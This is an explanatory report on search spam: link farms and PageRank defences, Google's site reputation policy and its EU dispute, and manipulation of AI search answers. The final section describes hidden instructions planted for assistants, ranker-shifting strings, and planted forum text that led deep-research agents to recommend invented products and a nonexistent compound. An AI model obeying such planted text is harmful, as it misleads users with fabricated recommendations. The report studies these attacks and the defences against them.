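Ntoulas and colleagues took random samples of pages from a large search engine's 2004 crawl and labelled them by hand. They judged 70% of the .biz pages to be spam, compared with 35% of the .us pages and 20% of the .com pages. By language, they judged 25% of the French pages to be spam, 22% of the German, 13.8% of the English and 9% of the Japanese.

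Other estimates from the period range from 6% to 22%. The lowest is a share of English-language pages and the highest is a share of hosts, so they aren't directly comparable, since one host may hold a single page and another a million. The labels are also uncertain because human judges often disagree about what counts as spam. Random samples also don't represent the pages searchers see. Castillo and Davison expect spam to be much more common among the top results, because spammers target them first.

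In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff and colleagues (2024) spent a year tracking the results that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo returned for 7,392 queries about product reviews. They studied affiliate marketing, in which a site earns a commission when a reader follows its link and buys something. Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Pages with more affiliate marketing also tended to have simpler text.

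Google's updates reduced affiliate spam, but the effect was mostly short-lived. Bevendorff and colleagues studied searches for product reviews, which are among the most commercial topics on the web, so their results are weak evidence about searches in general. An affiliate link also doesn't make a page spam, and they found that spam and harmless content were becoming harder to tell apart.

### Borrowed reputation

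Search engines also use a site's overall reputation to judge its individual pages. This helps a newspaper's latest article rank well before anyone has linked to it, but it also lets the newspaper sell that advantage to other businesses. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a payday lender that pays a respected website to publish its content and links. The lender's page then ranks higher than it would on the lender's own site. Google calls this site reputation abuse, and the search industry calls it parasite SEO.

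Google banned the practice in March 2024. Other new policies released with the ban covered pages mass-produced to gain rank, whether people or software wrote them, and expired domains bought for their old reputation. Google began enforcing the site reputation policy that May, according to a report at the time by Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site. Google relied on manual actions, in which an employee reviews a site and penalizes the offending section.

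Some publishers argued that they supervised their partners' content, so it was not third-party material. In November 2024 Google ruled that such oversight made no difference if the purpose was to exploit the host's ranking. In *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), Google also warned that moving the content to another part of the same site does not solve the problem. It may treat the move as an attempt to evade its policies and take broader action against the site.

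The policy changed some search results. When Google extended enforcement to Germany in January 2025, a search for discount codes that had previously returned many news websites no longer showed third-party content among its top results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025).

### The dispute over penalties

A search engine that finds manipulation can either ignore the faked signal, as nofollow and the 2016 version of Penguin do, or punish the site, as Google did when it removed BMW's site.

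The lending example shows how a penalty can deter manipulation. An applicant with a true score of 56 needs four more points to reach the threshold of 60. Suppose the bank catches half of those who add points. If it only removes the added points, the applicant pays 4 for a 50% chance of a loan worth 10, and gains 1 on average. If it also imposes a penalty worth 5 on everyone it catches, the applicant loses 1.5 on average and is better off not trying.

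But the bank will sometimes accuse applicants who did nothing wrong. If it wrongly decides that an applicant with a true score of 70 added four points, and removes them, the applicant still has 66 and gets the loan. With the penalty, the applicant loses 5 from the same mistake.

Website owners face the same risk. One study of phishing, a form of e-mail fraud, found that 76% of the pages the messages led to were on legitimate sites that criminals had broken into. Spammers break into sites too, so penalizing a whole site can punish the victim of an attack. A site that lets readers post comments may also carry spam that its owner did not write.

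Ranking changes can do similar damage even when they involve no accusation of manipulation. PPC Land, a marketing news site, described a meeting between Google staff and independent publishers who had lost much of their traffic after such changes. By its account, the staff acknowledged that the algorithm had unintentionally harmed good sites, but offered no compensation or quick recovery.

Large publishers complained to the European Union about the site reputation policy. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are ordinary sources of income for news organizations. A manual demotion could remove either from search almost overnight. The Current reported that ActMeraki, a German media company, complained in April 2025. Other European publisher groups raised similar concerns.

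The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy on 13 November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that regulates the largest online platforms. SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025) explains that the law requires Google to apply fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions to publishers in its search results. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) quotes the Commission as saying that the policy appeared to affect a "common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites". Kirkwood's *Breaking Down the EU’s Investigation into Google’s Search Policy* (2025) notes that the investigation is separate from another DMA case about whether Google favours its own services.

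Google called the investigation misguided. It argued that a payday lender's page on a trusted site deceives both users and ranking systems, and that sites that pay for position displace sites that compete on the merits of their content. It also said that a German court had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy reasonable and consistently applied.

A reader who trusts a newspaper may well also trust a lender's page on its site, though the lender has done nothing to earn that trust. But who supplied a page is only a rough guide to its quality. A newspaper may check a partner's product reviews as carefully as its own articles, and penalizing those reviews would then make the ranking less accurate.

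Google could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaching the DMA, or up to 20% for repeat offences, according to DW. In May 2026 Google offered the Commission changes to how it ranks news content, as The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026) reported.

Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), published on 28 August, announced that from 30 August manual actions under the policy would affect only searchers outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Inside the area, Google may gradually separate the affected section from its host. Eligible sites that dispute a penalty can now also go to mediation after asking Google to reconsider.

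In Europe, Google has replaced demotion with separation. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* that demotion pushes a page below the place it would otherwise hold, while separation only removes the benefit of its host's reputation. A coupon page with little value of its own may rank equally low either way, but a good review could still rank well on its own merits. The weakness of the European approach is its timing, because Google has not said how long separation takes, and a spammer can profit from the host's reputation until then.

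ITIF's *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) criticizes the outcome. The think tank gives the example of a reputable medical website with a low-quality page promoting online casinos. The original policy allowed Google to demote such pages.

The Commission welcomed the change. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier called it a "repeal", but Google says the policy still stands. According to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*, Regnier said Google Search would no longer demote press publications "solely for hosting third-party content". The Commission said it would monitor how Google applies the new rules, but did not announce that it had closed the investigation.

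## How link farms raise PageRank, and how they are countered

Sergey Brin and Larry Page designed PageRank at Stanford University in the 1990s, before they founded Google. It gives a link more weight if the page it comes from has a high score, and less if that page has many other links. The formula is public and simple, so anyone can work out how much a link farm adds to a page's score.

### The formula and the random surfer

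Write $r_i$ for the score of page $i$, $\mathrm{out}(j)$ for the number of links on page $j$, and $n$ for the number of pages on the web. Then

$$r_i=b\sum_{j\to i}\frac{r_j}{\mathrm{out}(j)}+\frac{1-b}{n}$$

where the sum covers every page $j$ that links to page $i$. The constant $b$, the damping factor, is usually about 0.85.

The formula describes a surfer who, at each step, follows a random link on the current page with probability $b$ and otherwise jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. If every page has at least one link, a page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run. The scores then add up to 1, so their average is $1/n$, which serves as the unit in the examples below.

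Random jumps give every page 0.15 units, even if nobody links to it. A spammer who creates a thousand pages therefore starts with 150 units spread among them. A link farm is meant to collect those units on one page.

### What a simple farm gains

Suppose a spammer creates $m$ supporting pages for one target page. Each supporting page has a single link, which leads to the target, and the target links back to all of them and to nothing else. Write $t$ for the target's score, $s$ for the score of each supporting page, and $x$ for the score that reaches the target through links from outside the farm, after damping. The formula gives

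$$s=\frac{bt}{m}+\frac{1-b}{n},\qquad t=x+bms+\frac{1-b}{n}$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$t=x+b^2t+\frac{b(1-b)m}{n}+\frac{1-b}{n}$$

and solving for $t$, with $1-b^2=(1-b)(1+b)$, gives

$$t=\frac{x}{1-b^2}+\frac{b}{1+b}\cdot\frac{m}{n}+\frac{1}{(1+b)n}$$

The last term is about half a unit, so it is negligible for a large farm. At $b=0.85$, the target's score is about $3.6x+0.46\,m/n$.

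The factor of 3.6 comes from the links back to the target. A surfer at the target follows a link to a supporting page with probability $b = 0.85$, then returns with the same probability. Each visit to the target therefore leads to another visit two steps later with probability $b^2 = 0.7225$, and the sum $1+b^2+b^4+\dots$ comes to 3.6.

A target page that receives 20 units of PageRank from outside links has a score of 20.15 units if none of its own links leads back to it. If it exchanges links with 1,000 supporting pages, its score rises to 532, about 26 times as much. The outside links contribute 72 units of this and the supporting pages 459. If the supporting pages linked to the target but it did not link back, its score would be only 148.

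The thousandth supporting page adds as much PageRank as the first, whereas each repetition of a keyword under BM25 adds less than the one before. With the same outside links, the spammer could reach 10,000 units using about 21,600 supporting pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, assume that time and the cost of domain names, hosting and hardware limit the size of a farm.

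Outside links raise the target's PageRank much more than supporting pages do. In the example, the 20 units from outside raise it as much as 157 supporting pages. This explains why spammers post comments on respected blogs even though they can produce pages of their own.

### Why this structure is the best one

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives a single target a higher score. In their model a page cannot link to itself, so score that leaves the target needs at least two steps to return. Each step removes 15% of the score being passed, so a longer loop would return less.

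A supporting page raises the target's score most by linking only to the target. If it links to another supporting page, part of its score takes an extra step to reach the target, and if it links to a page outside the farm, that part may never arrive. Links from outside the farm should lead straight to the target for the same reason. The target should link only to supporting pages, and a link to one of them is enough to complete the loop.

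When the target page links to every supporting page, a search engine's crawler that finds the target can follow those links to all of them. This helps because a page cannot pass on any score until the search engine knows about it.

### Alliances between farms

Two spammers who already have farms can both gain by joining them. Suppose one has 1,000 supporting pages and the other 3,000, and neither has any outside links. The formulas of Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina give these scores, in units of $1/n$:

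| Arrangement | Smaller farm's target | Larger farm's target | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate farms | 460 | 1,379 | 1,839 |
| Every supporting page links to both targets | 919 | 919 | 1,839 |
| Targets link only to each other | 1,632 | 1,770 | 3,402 |

When two spammers combine their link farms, sharing the supporting pages only moves score from the larger farm's target page to the smaller one's. Both spammers benefit if their target pages link to each other instead of to the supporting pages.

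The 4,002 pages have a total score of 4,002 units in each arrangement. In a separate farm, every second step of the loop lands on a supporting page, where the score doesn't help the spammer. When the targets link only to each other, each supporting page has only the 0.15 units it gets from random jumps, and the targets have the rest.

By joining the alliance, the owner of the larger farm gains on the rest of the web but loses most of their lead over the partner. The larger farm's target page had three times the score of the smaller farm's before the alliance, and has only 8% more afterwards. If both owners sell the same product, the owner of the larger farm may prefer not to join.

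Larger alliances can also benefit every member. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina consider ten farms, the smallest with 1,000 supporting pages and the largest with 10,000. If every target links to all the others, the PageRank of the smallest farm's target rises from 460 units to about 4,150, and that of the largest farm's target from about 4,600 to 5,200. If each target instead links only to the next, forming a ring, the largest farm contributes more than it gets back. Its owner would do better alone with more than 9,091 supporting pages, and so should leave or charge the others for staying.

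The same arithmetic determines which farms an alliance should admit. Two allied farms with 20 and 10 supporting pages both gain from a third only if it has at least 16. When every target links to every other, a new farm has to be slightly larger than the average member.

The choice of links also determines how the members of an alliance divide the gain. Four farms with 100 supporting pages each can connect their targets in 1,606 ways that maximize the targets' combined score. Depending on the arrangement, one target's score can range from 32 to 165 units. Alone it would have about 46, so a careless spammer can join an alliance with the highest possible total and still end up with a lower score.

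### Finding farms by their shape

The best structure for a link farm is also easy to spot. Software builds most large farms, and it tends to give thousands of pages exactly the same number of links. Fetterly and colleagues looked for link counts that were much more common than the usual distribution predicts, and found that the vast majority of pages with those counts were spam.

Zhang and colleagues instead divided the total PageRank of a group of pages by the amount that reaches the group from outside. Allied targets pass score to one another, so their ratio approaches its maximum of $1/(1-b)$, which is about 6.7 at the usual damping factor of $b = 0.85$. Bloggers who often link to one another can also produce a high ratio, so the test finds close-knit groups but does not establish whether they are spam.

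A spammer can disguise a farm by making it less regular, but this lowers the target's score. In the example, the target's score falls from 532 units to 131 if each supporting page gives half its score to an unrelated outside page and the rest to the target. If each gives only a tenth to the outside page, the target's score falls to 386. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina expect spammers to stay fairly close to the best structure for this reason. They also show that a tangled farm has the same effect as a simple one with some equivalent number of supporting pages.

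### TrustRank

A search engine can start from pages it knows to be good instead of looking for suspicious link patterns. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed this method, TrustRank, in 2004. It relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to spam, though spam pages often link to good ones.

People first inspect a small set of sites and keep the good ones as seeds. Inspection is slow, so the choice of sites matters. A useful seed leads to much of the web within a few links, and the search engine can look for such sites by running PageRank with every link reversed. The original experiment used fewer than 200 seeds.

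Trust then spreads from the seeds along links. The calculation is the same as for PageRank, except that the random surfer always jumps to a seed. With $k$ seeds, the trust score of page $i$ is

$$\tau_i=b\sum_{j\to i}\frac{\tau_j}{\mathrm{out}(j)}+(1-b)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is $1/k$ for a seed and 0 for every other page.

Trust decays with distance, because each step multiplies it by $b$ and divides it among the links on the page. A seed with ten links passes 8.5% of its trust to each page it links to. If those pages also have ten links each, a page two steps from the seed receives 0.7% along that path.

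TrustRank removes the farm's main source of score, the term $0.46\,m/n$, because supporting pages no longer get anything from random jumps. A farm that no trusted page leads to therefore scores zero, whatever its size. The other term remains, so any trust that reaches the target from outside still grows by a factor of 3.6 as it goes round the loop, even with a single supporting page.

Spammers therefore need links from trusted sites, or from sites close to them. They can still get these through comment spam, expired domains and break-ins, or by publishing something useful that attracts links and then linking from it to the target to pass the trust on.

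TrustRank can also lower the scores of honest sites. Ordinary PageRank gives a new page 0.15 units before anyone has linked to it, whereas TrustRank gives it nothing. If the inspectors read only English and choose only English-language seeds, a good Polish site might score lower than a mediocre English one because few links lead from the seeds to the Polish web. More seeds would help, but somebody has to inspect them and check later that they are still good.

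### Spam mass

A low trust score may mean only that a page is obscure. Spam mass instead measures how much of a page's PageRank comes from pages that are not on a list of known good ones. The search engine calculates the ordinary score $r_i$, and then a second score $\tilde r_i$ in which random jumps lead only to pages on the list. The relative spam mass is

$$\mathrm{Mass}(i)=\frac{r_i-\tilde r_i}{r_i}$$

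Suppose that, in the farm with 1,000 supporting pages, all the outside score comes from good pages and the list includes every good page. Cutting off the jumps to the farm leaves the target with 72 of its 532 units, so its relative mass is 0.86. An obscure but legitimate page with a few links from good sites would have a relative mass close to 0.

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and two colleagues tested the method on the search engine AltaVista's full index from August 2003, which covered 31 million sites. It flagged about 25,000 sites, and the researchers report that around 95% of these were targets of very large link farms. That would leave roughly 1,250 sites flagged by mistake, few enough for people to check by hand. The 95% is the method's precision, the share of flagged sites that are spam, and doesn't measure how many farms the method missed.

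The method misses targets that get most of their score from outside links. If the spammer in the example raised the outside score from 20 units to 200, the target's total would rise to 1,181 units and its relative mass would fall to 0.39, so the page would rank higher and look less like spam. Outside links are harder to get than supporting pages, so the method at least makes spamming more difficult.

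The method also treats every page missing from the list as a possible source of spam, and no list is complete. Members of a large hobby forum may link to each other's sites for good reasons, but if the forum is missing from the list, those sites could have a relative mass close to 1. A search engine that demotes flagged sites without checking them would wrongly demote these sites.

### Spreading distrust

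To spread distrust, the search engine starts from known spam pages and follows links backwards, on the principle that people who link to spam are often spammers themselves. Krishnan and Raj proposed one version, Anti-Trust Rank, in 2006. It amounts to running PageRank with the links reversed and with random jumps that lead only to known spam.

Passing distrust backwards, from spam pages to the pages that link to them, makes sabotage harder, because firms normally control what their own pages link to. If distrust followed links forwards, a firm could harm a competitor by linking to it from a spam page, a problem that later arose with Google's Penguin update.

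Site owners do not completely control where their pages link. Readers of an honest blog may post links to spam in the comments. A teacher's list of useful sites may include one whose domain has since expired and passed to a spammer. Neither the blogger nor the teacher has endorsed the spam, but both pages receive distrust.

Reversed PageRank divides a spam page's distrust among all the pages that link to it, so a spammer can reduce each page's share by adding supporting pages. If 1,000 supporting pages and one allied target link to a known spam target, the ally receives less than a thousandth of the spam target's distrust through that direct link. The search engine could pass the full amount to every linking page, but then a blog with one spam comment linking to the target would receive as much distrust as a deliberate ally. Distrust also never reaches a new farm whose pages link to no known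 spam.

### The limit on false identities

All these defences depend on somebody labelling certain pages as good or bad. Without those labels, a ranking that uses only links cannot be safe from false identities.

In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as several, and the false identities vouch for one another. This can occur in any system where reputation depends on what participants report about each other. A link farm is a Sybil attack on PageRank in which the supporting pages are the false identities.

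Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation measure can resist such attacks. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), lecture slides that draw on a textbook chapter Friedman co-wrote, defines the terms. A measure is symmetric if relabelling the participants changes nothing except the labels, and rank-sybilproof if nobody can improve their position by creating false identities. PageRank is symmetric because a page's score depends only on its place in the network of links.

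The two properties conflict because a page owner can copy the whole network. Suppose page A ranks below page B. The owner of A creates a new page for every existing page, with the same links among the copies. The two halves are now identical, so a symmetric measure must give B's copy the same score as B. The owner of A controls that copy, and so has a page that ranks level with B. The argument doesn't apply to a measure that gives every page the same score, but such a measure is useless for ranking.

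According to Loiseau, the theorem holds even if an attacker can add only one false identity, so it doesn't depend on copying the whole web, which nobody could do. In the farm example, one supporting page raises the target's score from 20 units to 73.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- New identities, and links between them, cost nothing.
- The measure uses only the network of links. A search engine also looks at a page's text, its age and what users click on.
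- An attacker can divide the trust that others have given among the false identities, but cannot increase the total. Links stolen from other people's sites are a separate problem.

The result also shows only that a gain is possible in some network. Not every page can necessarily gain, and the gain may be small. For PageRank, the farm formula gives the size of the gain.

### Why trusted pages make a difference

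Starting a measure from a chosen trusted page makes it asymmetric. A spammer can copy that page's text and links, but the copy is not trusted, so the copying argument fails. Whether such a measure resists false identities depends on how it uses the trusted page. Loiseau compares two measures that use it differently.

Maximum flow treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust it expresses. A page's reputation is the largest flow that can reach it from the trusted page. False identities cannot raise that reputation, because any flow they receive must come through the same links from honest pages. A page's owner can still change the ranking, though. Suppose A has a reputation of 5 and B has 6, of which 4 arrives through A. If A's owner removes the link to B, B drops to 2 and A overtakes it.

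PathRank ranks pages by their shortest path from the trusted page, where a link that expresses more trust counts as shorter. If B ranks above A, B's shortest path cannot run through A, so A's owner cannot lengthen it. The owner also cannot shorten A's own path by adding new pages. PathRank is therefore rank-sybilproof, meaning that owners cannot raise a page's rank by creating fake pages, but it ignores links that are not on a shortest path. A page with one link from a site near the trusted page ranks above a page with a thousand links from sites slightly further away.

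TrustRank lies between these measures and ordinary PageRank. It takes more links into account than PathRank does, but the loop in a link farm still multiplies any trust that enters it, so false identities remain useful to a spammer who receives some trust.

In *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank*, Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues (2018) define a ranking's spam resistance as the cost of the pages a spammer takes over divided by the score the spammer ends up with. They assume that the spammer can create pages and links for free and can take over existing pages at a cost, except those in a trusted set. They also use a copying argument to show that any ranking that ignores the trusted set can give a spammer half of the total score for free.

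Personalized PageRank, in which the surfer's random jumps all go to one trusted page, resists link farms much better. New pages receive no score unless an existing page links to them, so the spammer has to take over pages that already have a good score. But the trusted page and pages near it rank too high. At the usual damping, the trusted page alone receives at least 15% of all the score on the web.

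Farach-Colton and colleagues reduce the distortion by repeating the calculation from several trusted pages. They give each page the lowest of its scores and then rescale the results to add up to 1. A page that ranks too high because it is close to one trusted page will usually get a more accurate score from a distant one. With $k$ trusted pages, the method keeps the spam resistance of personalized PageRank to within a factor of about $3k$. It guarantees low distortion only on a web where a random surfer's location soon stops depending on the starting page.

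Even when spam resistance in this sense is high, some attacks can be cheap. If a trusted page has only a few links, taking over the pages it links to becomes very profitable, and the search engine has to make that difficult, for example by having somebody watch them. The theory also assumes that nobody can buy space on a trusted page. A newspaper that rents part of its site to a payday lender breaks that assumption, and the lender then needs no link farm.

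## Manipulating the answers of AI search systems

An AI search system reads web pages and writes an answer that cites a few of them. Google has two such features: AI Overviews, which appear above the ordinary results, and AI Mode, which works like a conversation. Site owners now need the language model that writes the answer to use their page and describe their product favourably, in addition to needing a high rank.

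### From question to answer

AI search systems typically work in three stages. A retriever searches an index and picks perhaps a hundred candidate pages. A reranker compares each candidate with the question more closely and keeps the best five or ten. A language model then reads those pages and writes the answer.

A site owner can influence every stage. For example, a baker might want the system to recommend the shop to people who ask where to buy sourdough. Many retrievers still match words, so the page needs to contain "sourdough", preferably in its title and description too. The reranker scores pages higher when they answer the question early and directly. The language model compares the shop with others, so it helps to give reasons to choose it, such as a prize or a customer's praise.

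A page that just misses a cutoff between stages has no influence on the answer. In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) rewrote pages that had been reaching the language model, and 5.8% of them fell from tenth place to eleventh and no longer reached it.

The model reads the remaining pages together, so text on one page can also hurt another page's chances, whereas under a keyword formula the baker's text has almost no effect on another bakery's score. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) reports attacks on live systems, including Bing Copilot and Perplexity, that promoted the attacker's content and demoted competitors.

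### Three kinds of editing

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means editing content so that an AI search system cites or recommends it more often. It covers three practices:

- **Adding real evidence.** The baker publishes prices, ingredients and the result of a bread competition. Readers benefit too, so this is improvement and not gaming.
- **Persuasive rewriting.** The baker states the same facts more confidently, or adds praise and unflattering comparisons with other bakeries. Readers can see this text and judge it for themselves.
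- **Writing for the model alone.** The baker adds text that is of no use to readers, such as an instruction to the model or a meaningless string that happens to shift its output. Owners may hide such text from visitors.

A system that reads only the page cannot tell invented evidence from real evidence. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore separate honest from malicious optimization by whether the content is true and can be checked. They also cite a Microsoft report on "Summarize with AI" links that contained hidden instructions for assistants to recommend particular companies.

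Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term generative engine optimization (GEO), reported in 2024 that adding citations, quotations or statistics could raise a page's visibility in AI answers by up to about 40%. But they gave the edited page directly to the language model, so their test skipped retrieval and reranking. Later researchers have included these stages and compared many more kinds of edit.

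### Which edits change a ranking

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 methods on the same 729 items, most of them products. Each item belonged to a list of seven to ten. The researchers edited one description at a time and had a language model rank the list in ten random orders, then took the item's median rank. For a list of $L$ items, they define the gain as

$$\mathrm{gain}=\frac{r_{\mathrm{before}}-r_{\mathrm{after}}}{L-1}$$

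so an item that moves from last place to first has a gain of 1. In a list of ten, a gain of 0.1 is a little under one place.

They also tested two filters. One uses a second language model to judge whether a description contains text meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. The other looks for promotional words and phrases. Each filter wrongly flags 6% of the original descriptions, and together they wrongly flag 10%. The table shows the results for the main ranker, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

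| Edit | Gain | Share flagged by the model filter | Gain left after the model filter | Gain left after both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated drafts, tested on the ranker (drafted by Qwen-14B) | 0.177 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| Repeated drafts, tested on the ranker (drafted by Llama-8B) | 0.179 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| Several rewriting styles combined | 0.125 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 76% | 0.020 | 0.007 |
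| Added statistics | 0.090 | 74% | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| More authoritative tone | 0.083 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| Strings computed from the ranker's internals | 0.013–0.031 | 55–100% | about 0 | about 0 |

The most effective method required only submitting drafts to the ranker and checking where they placed. It raised items by about 1.6 places in a list of ten and moved 24% of them to the top. Attackers with full access to the ranker's internals did worst. They computed their strings without knowing the platform's instructions to the model, and the strings largely stopped working when those instructions changed.

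Ordinary rewriting of the descriptions required no access to the ranker, and several styles improved rank by about one place. Since the ranker's only input was the descriptions, an invented statistic could help as much as a real one.

The model filter caught about three quarters of the edits that added quotations or statistics, but only a tenth of those that made the tone more authoritative. A seller who adds genuine test results may be more likely to be flagged than one who merely boasts. The word filter caught 74% of the combined rewrites but only 19% of the added statistics. A third kind of filter, which looks for improbable sequences of words, caught only the computed strings. Although the researchers told the program that drafted the most effective edits to avoid promotional words, more than 40% of its texts contained one. No attacker tested its text against the model filter, so that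 filter may catch fewer edits in practice.

The size of the gains depends heavily on the test. No method gained more than 0.099 on GPT-4o-mini, the hardest of the four language models to influence. Nimase and colleagues also scored one set of published attack texts with two evaluation programs. The average gain was 0.25 with the original program and 0.05 with their own, which used different instructions and averaged over more product orders. Gains from separate papers are therefore hard to compare, and all of these were measured on small, older models outside any live service.

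### Getting past retrieval

Kim and colleagues built a complete system with 171,003 web pages and ran questions from nine subject areas through it. For each question, they picked one of the ten pages that reached the language model and had another model rewrite it without seeing the question. They then put the rewritten page back in the index and ran the search again.

On average, the ten rewriting strategies made the pages less visible when they changed only the main text. The share of pages retrieved in the top 20 fell from 58% to 53%, and the share cited in the final answer fell from 50% to 47%. Some rewrites replaced common words with rare ones, such as "sleeping" with "somnolence", and no longer matched what people typed. The worst strategy, AutoGEO, cut the citation rate to 39%, even though it follows rules learned from the pages that AI systems tend to cite.

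The experimental design exaggerates some of this loss. Every chosen page started among the ten that reached the model, so at the reranking stage a rewrite could only keep it there or remove it. The loss at retrieval also depends on the retriever matching words. With a retriever that compares meanings, the share in the top 20 fell only from 68% to 66%.

Rewriting only the title, description, headings and machine-readable labels worked better, raising the share in the top 20 to 71% and the citation rate to 52%. A method that tailored its edits to each stage raised the citation rate to 58%. This gain is much smaller than the one Aggarwal and colleagues reported, although they measured how much of the answer drew on a page, not how often the answer cited it. In shopping, every strategy that Kim and colleagues compared across subjects reduced citations, perhaps because product pages are already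 well organized.

*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied deployed AI search systems. According to the summary of its result in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026), retrieval removes the older kinds of search spam, but manipulation aimed at the language model still works. One likely reason is that AI systems often get their pages from an ordinary search engine, as Microsoft's Copilot does from Bing. That engine's defences against keyword stuffing and link farms then protect the AI system too, but they were not built to catch a fluent page that overstates a product's merits.

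A manipulator still has to get the system to retrieve the page, which is difficult with a new site. They can avoid this problem by adding text to a page the system already retrieves.

### Planted text on public forums

Anyone can comment on Reddit or edit Wikipedia. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied how such text affects deep-research agents, AI systems that run many searches and write a long report. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Pages with user-generated content made up 17–23% of the pages retrieved, and the same ones appeared repeatedly. One YouTube video appeared for all 11 questions in a group on product comparisons.

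The researchers intercepted the search results before they reached the agent and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the snippet from one frequently retrieved page. They did not post anything online. The agents retrieved that page in 57–76% of runs, and when they did, 38–51% of the reports mentioned the invented name. For Co-STORM, this works out to about 31% of all reports.

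The attack's success varied by topic. After retrieving the planted text, the agents mentioned an invented roadside assistance company in 67–100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The attack also worked when the agents received whole Reddit threads of which the planted text made up no more than 4%, with mention rates of 30–53%.

After publicity about an early version of the paper, a Reddit community on medical supplements recognized that it was a target and changed its moderation. Zhang and colleagues then tested 460 questions about supplements with little evidence behind them. In 10% of reports, a single altered page led Co-STORM to recommend a compound that doesn't exist.

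All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, and newer models may be harder to manipulate. The researchers did not attack commercial agents, because they would have had to plant false text on the live web. But they found that about 12% of Gemini Deep Research's citations led to user-generated content, compared with 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's. The lower rate suggests that a developer can avoid most of this exposure. Blocking all user-generated content in the open systems stopped the attack but also made the reports worse. Simple tests for unusual text did not reliably find the planted words.

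### Detecting manipulated text

Filters for gibberish or dangerous content miss planted praise that is fluent and harmless in tone. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) checks for persuasion instead. A language model scores each text on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads the reader to a conclusion. The platform moves flagged items to the bottom and records the reason so that sellers can contest the flag.

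One study tested a detector on 1,152 attacks on product listings and web passages. Some attacks appended an analysis that concluded in favour of the item, and the others appended invented reviews. The analyses raised the share of target items in the top three from 16.5% to 47%, and the reviews raised it to 67%. The detector caught 89.6% of the analyses and 96.2% of the reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts.

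Even that low rate of false alarms is a problem if manipulation is rare. If 100 of 10,000 listings are manipulated, the detector would catch about 93 of them at these rates but also flag about 119 honest ones, so most of the sellers it demotes would have done nothing wrong. It also did much worse on web passages, catching only 50% of the analyses and 77% of the reviews. It misses texts that succeed without using arguments.

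Li and colleagues tried a different defence on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They trained a reranker to place an original page above its optimized version, and gave the language model written guidance on which sources to trust. The defence reduced the share of answers that used the optimized page as a source from 50.3% to 6.2%, and the answers still drew on other pages about as much as before. Simply warning the model about manipulated sources reduced the share only to 47%.

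The 50.3% figure does not measure how much the optimization helped, because the models might have used many of the original pages too. The rewritten pages also kept the facts of the originals. Li and colleagues call them attacks because of the purpose they assume the rewriting had, but they accept that good pages also contain statistics, citations and confident prose. An honest baker who used the same software to tidy up a page could also lose rank.

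### Google's response

On 15 May 2026, Google changed the definition of spam at the top of its policy to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) explains that the change clarified what the existing rules cover and added no new ones.

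Those rules clearly forbid some GEO tactics, including hidden text, mass-produced pages that add nothing for users, and spam posted in forums. They do not forbid a site from adding real evidence, and they do not make clear whether persuasive rewriting is allowed. They also do not mention a common tactic in which a firm publishes a list of the best products in its field and puts its own first.

Google enforces the policy partly through spam updates, which are notable improvements to its automated detection. The June 2026 update was the first after the change in wording, and Southern (2026), in *Google Spam Update Rolls Out, AI Manipulation In Scope*, noted that it covered manipulation of AI answers. Another update in the summer seemed to target pages that site owners had mass-produced with AI, according to Montti (2026) in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*.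 In December, Google announced a further update, with new guidance on why sites cannot reverse some ranking losses, as Montti (2026) reports in *Google Announces December 2026 Spam Update*.

The self-promoting lists have become less effective. The search consultant Lily Ray found that AI Overviews cited them 38% less, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*. Of the AI answers that did cite such a list, 83% left out the firm that published it, so a firm's list may give the system competitors to recommend instead. Google might have caused the fall in citations, but it could also have come from firms taking their lists down.

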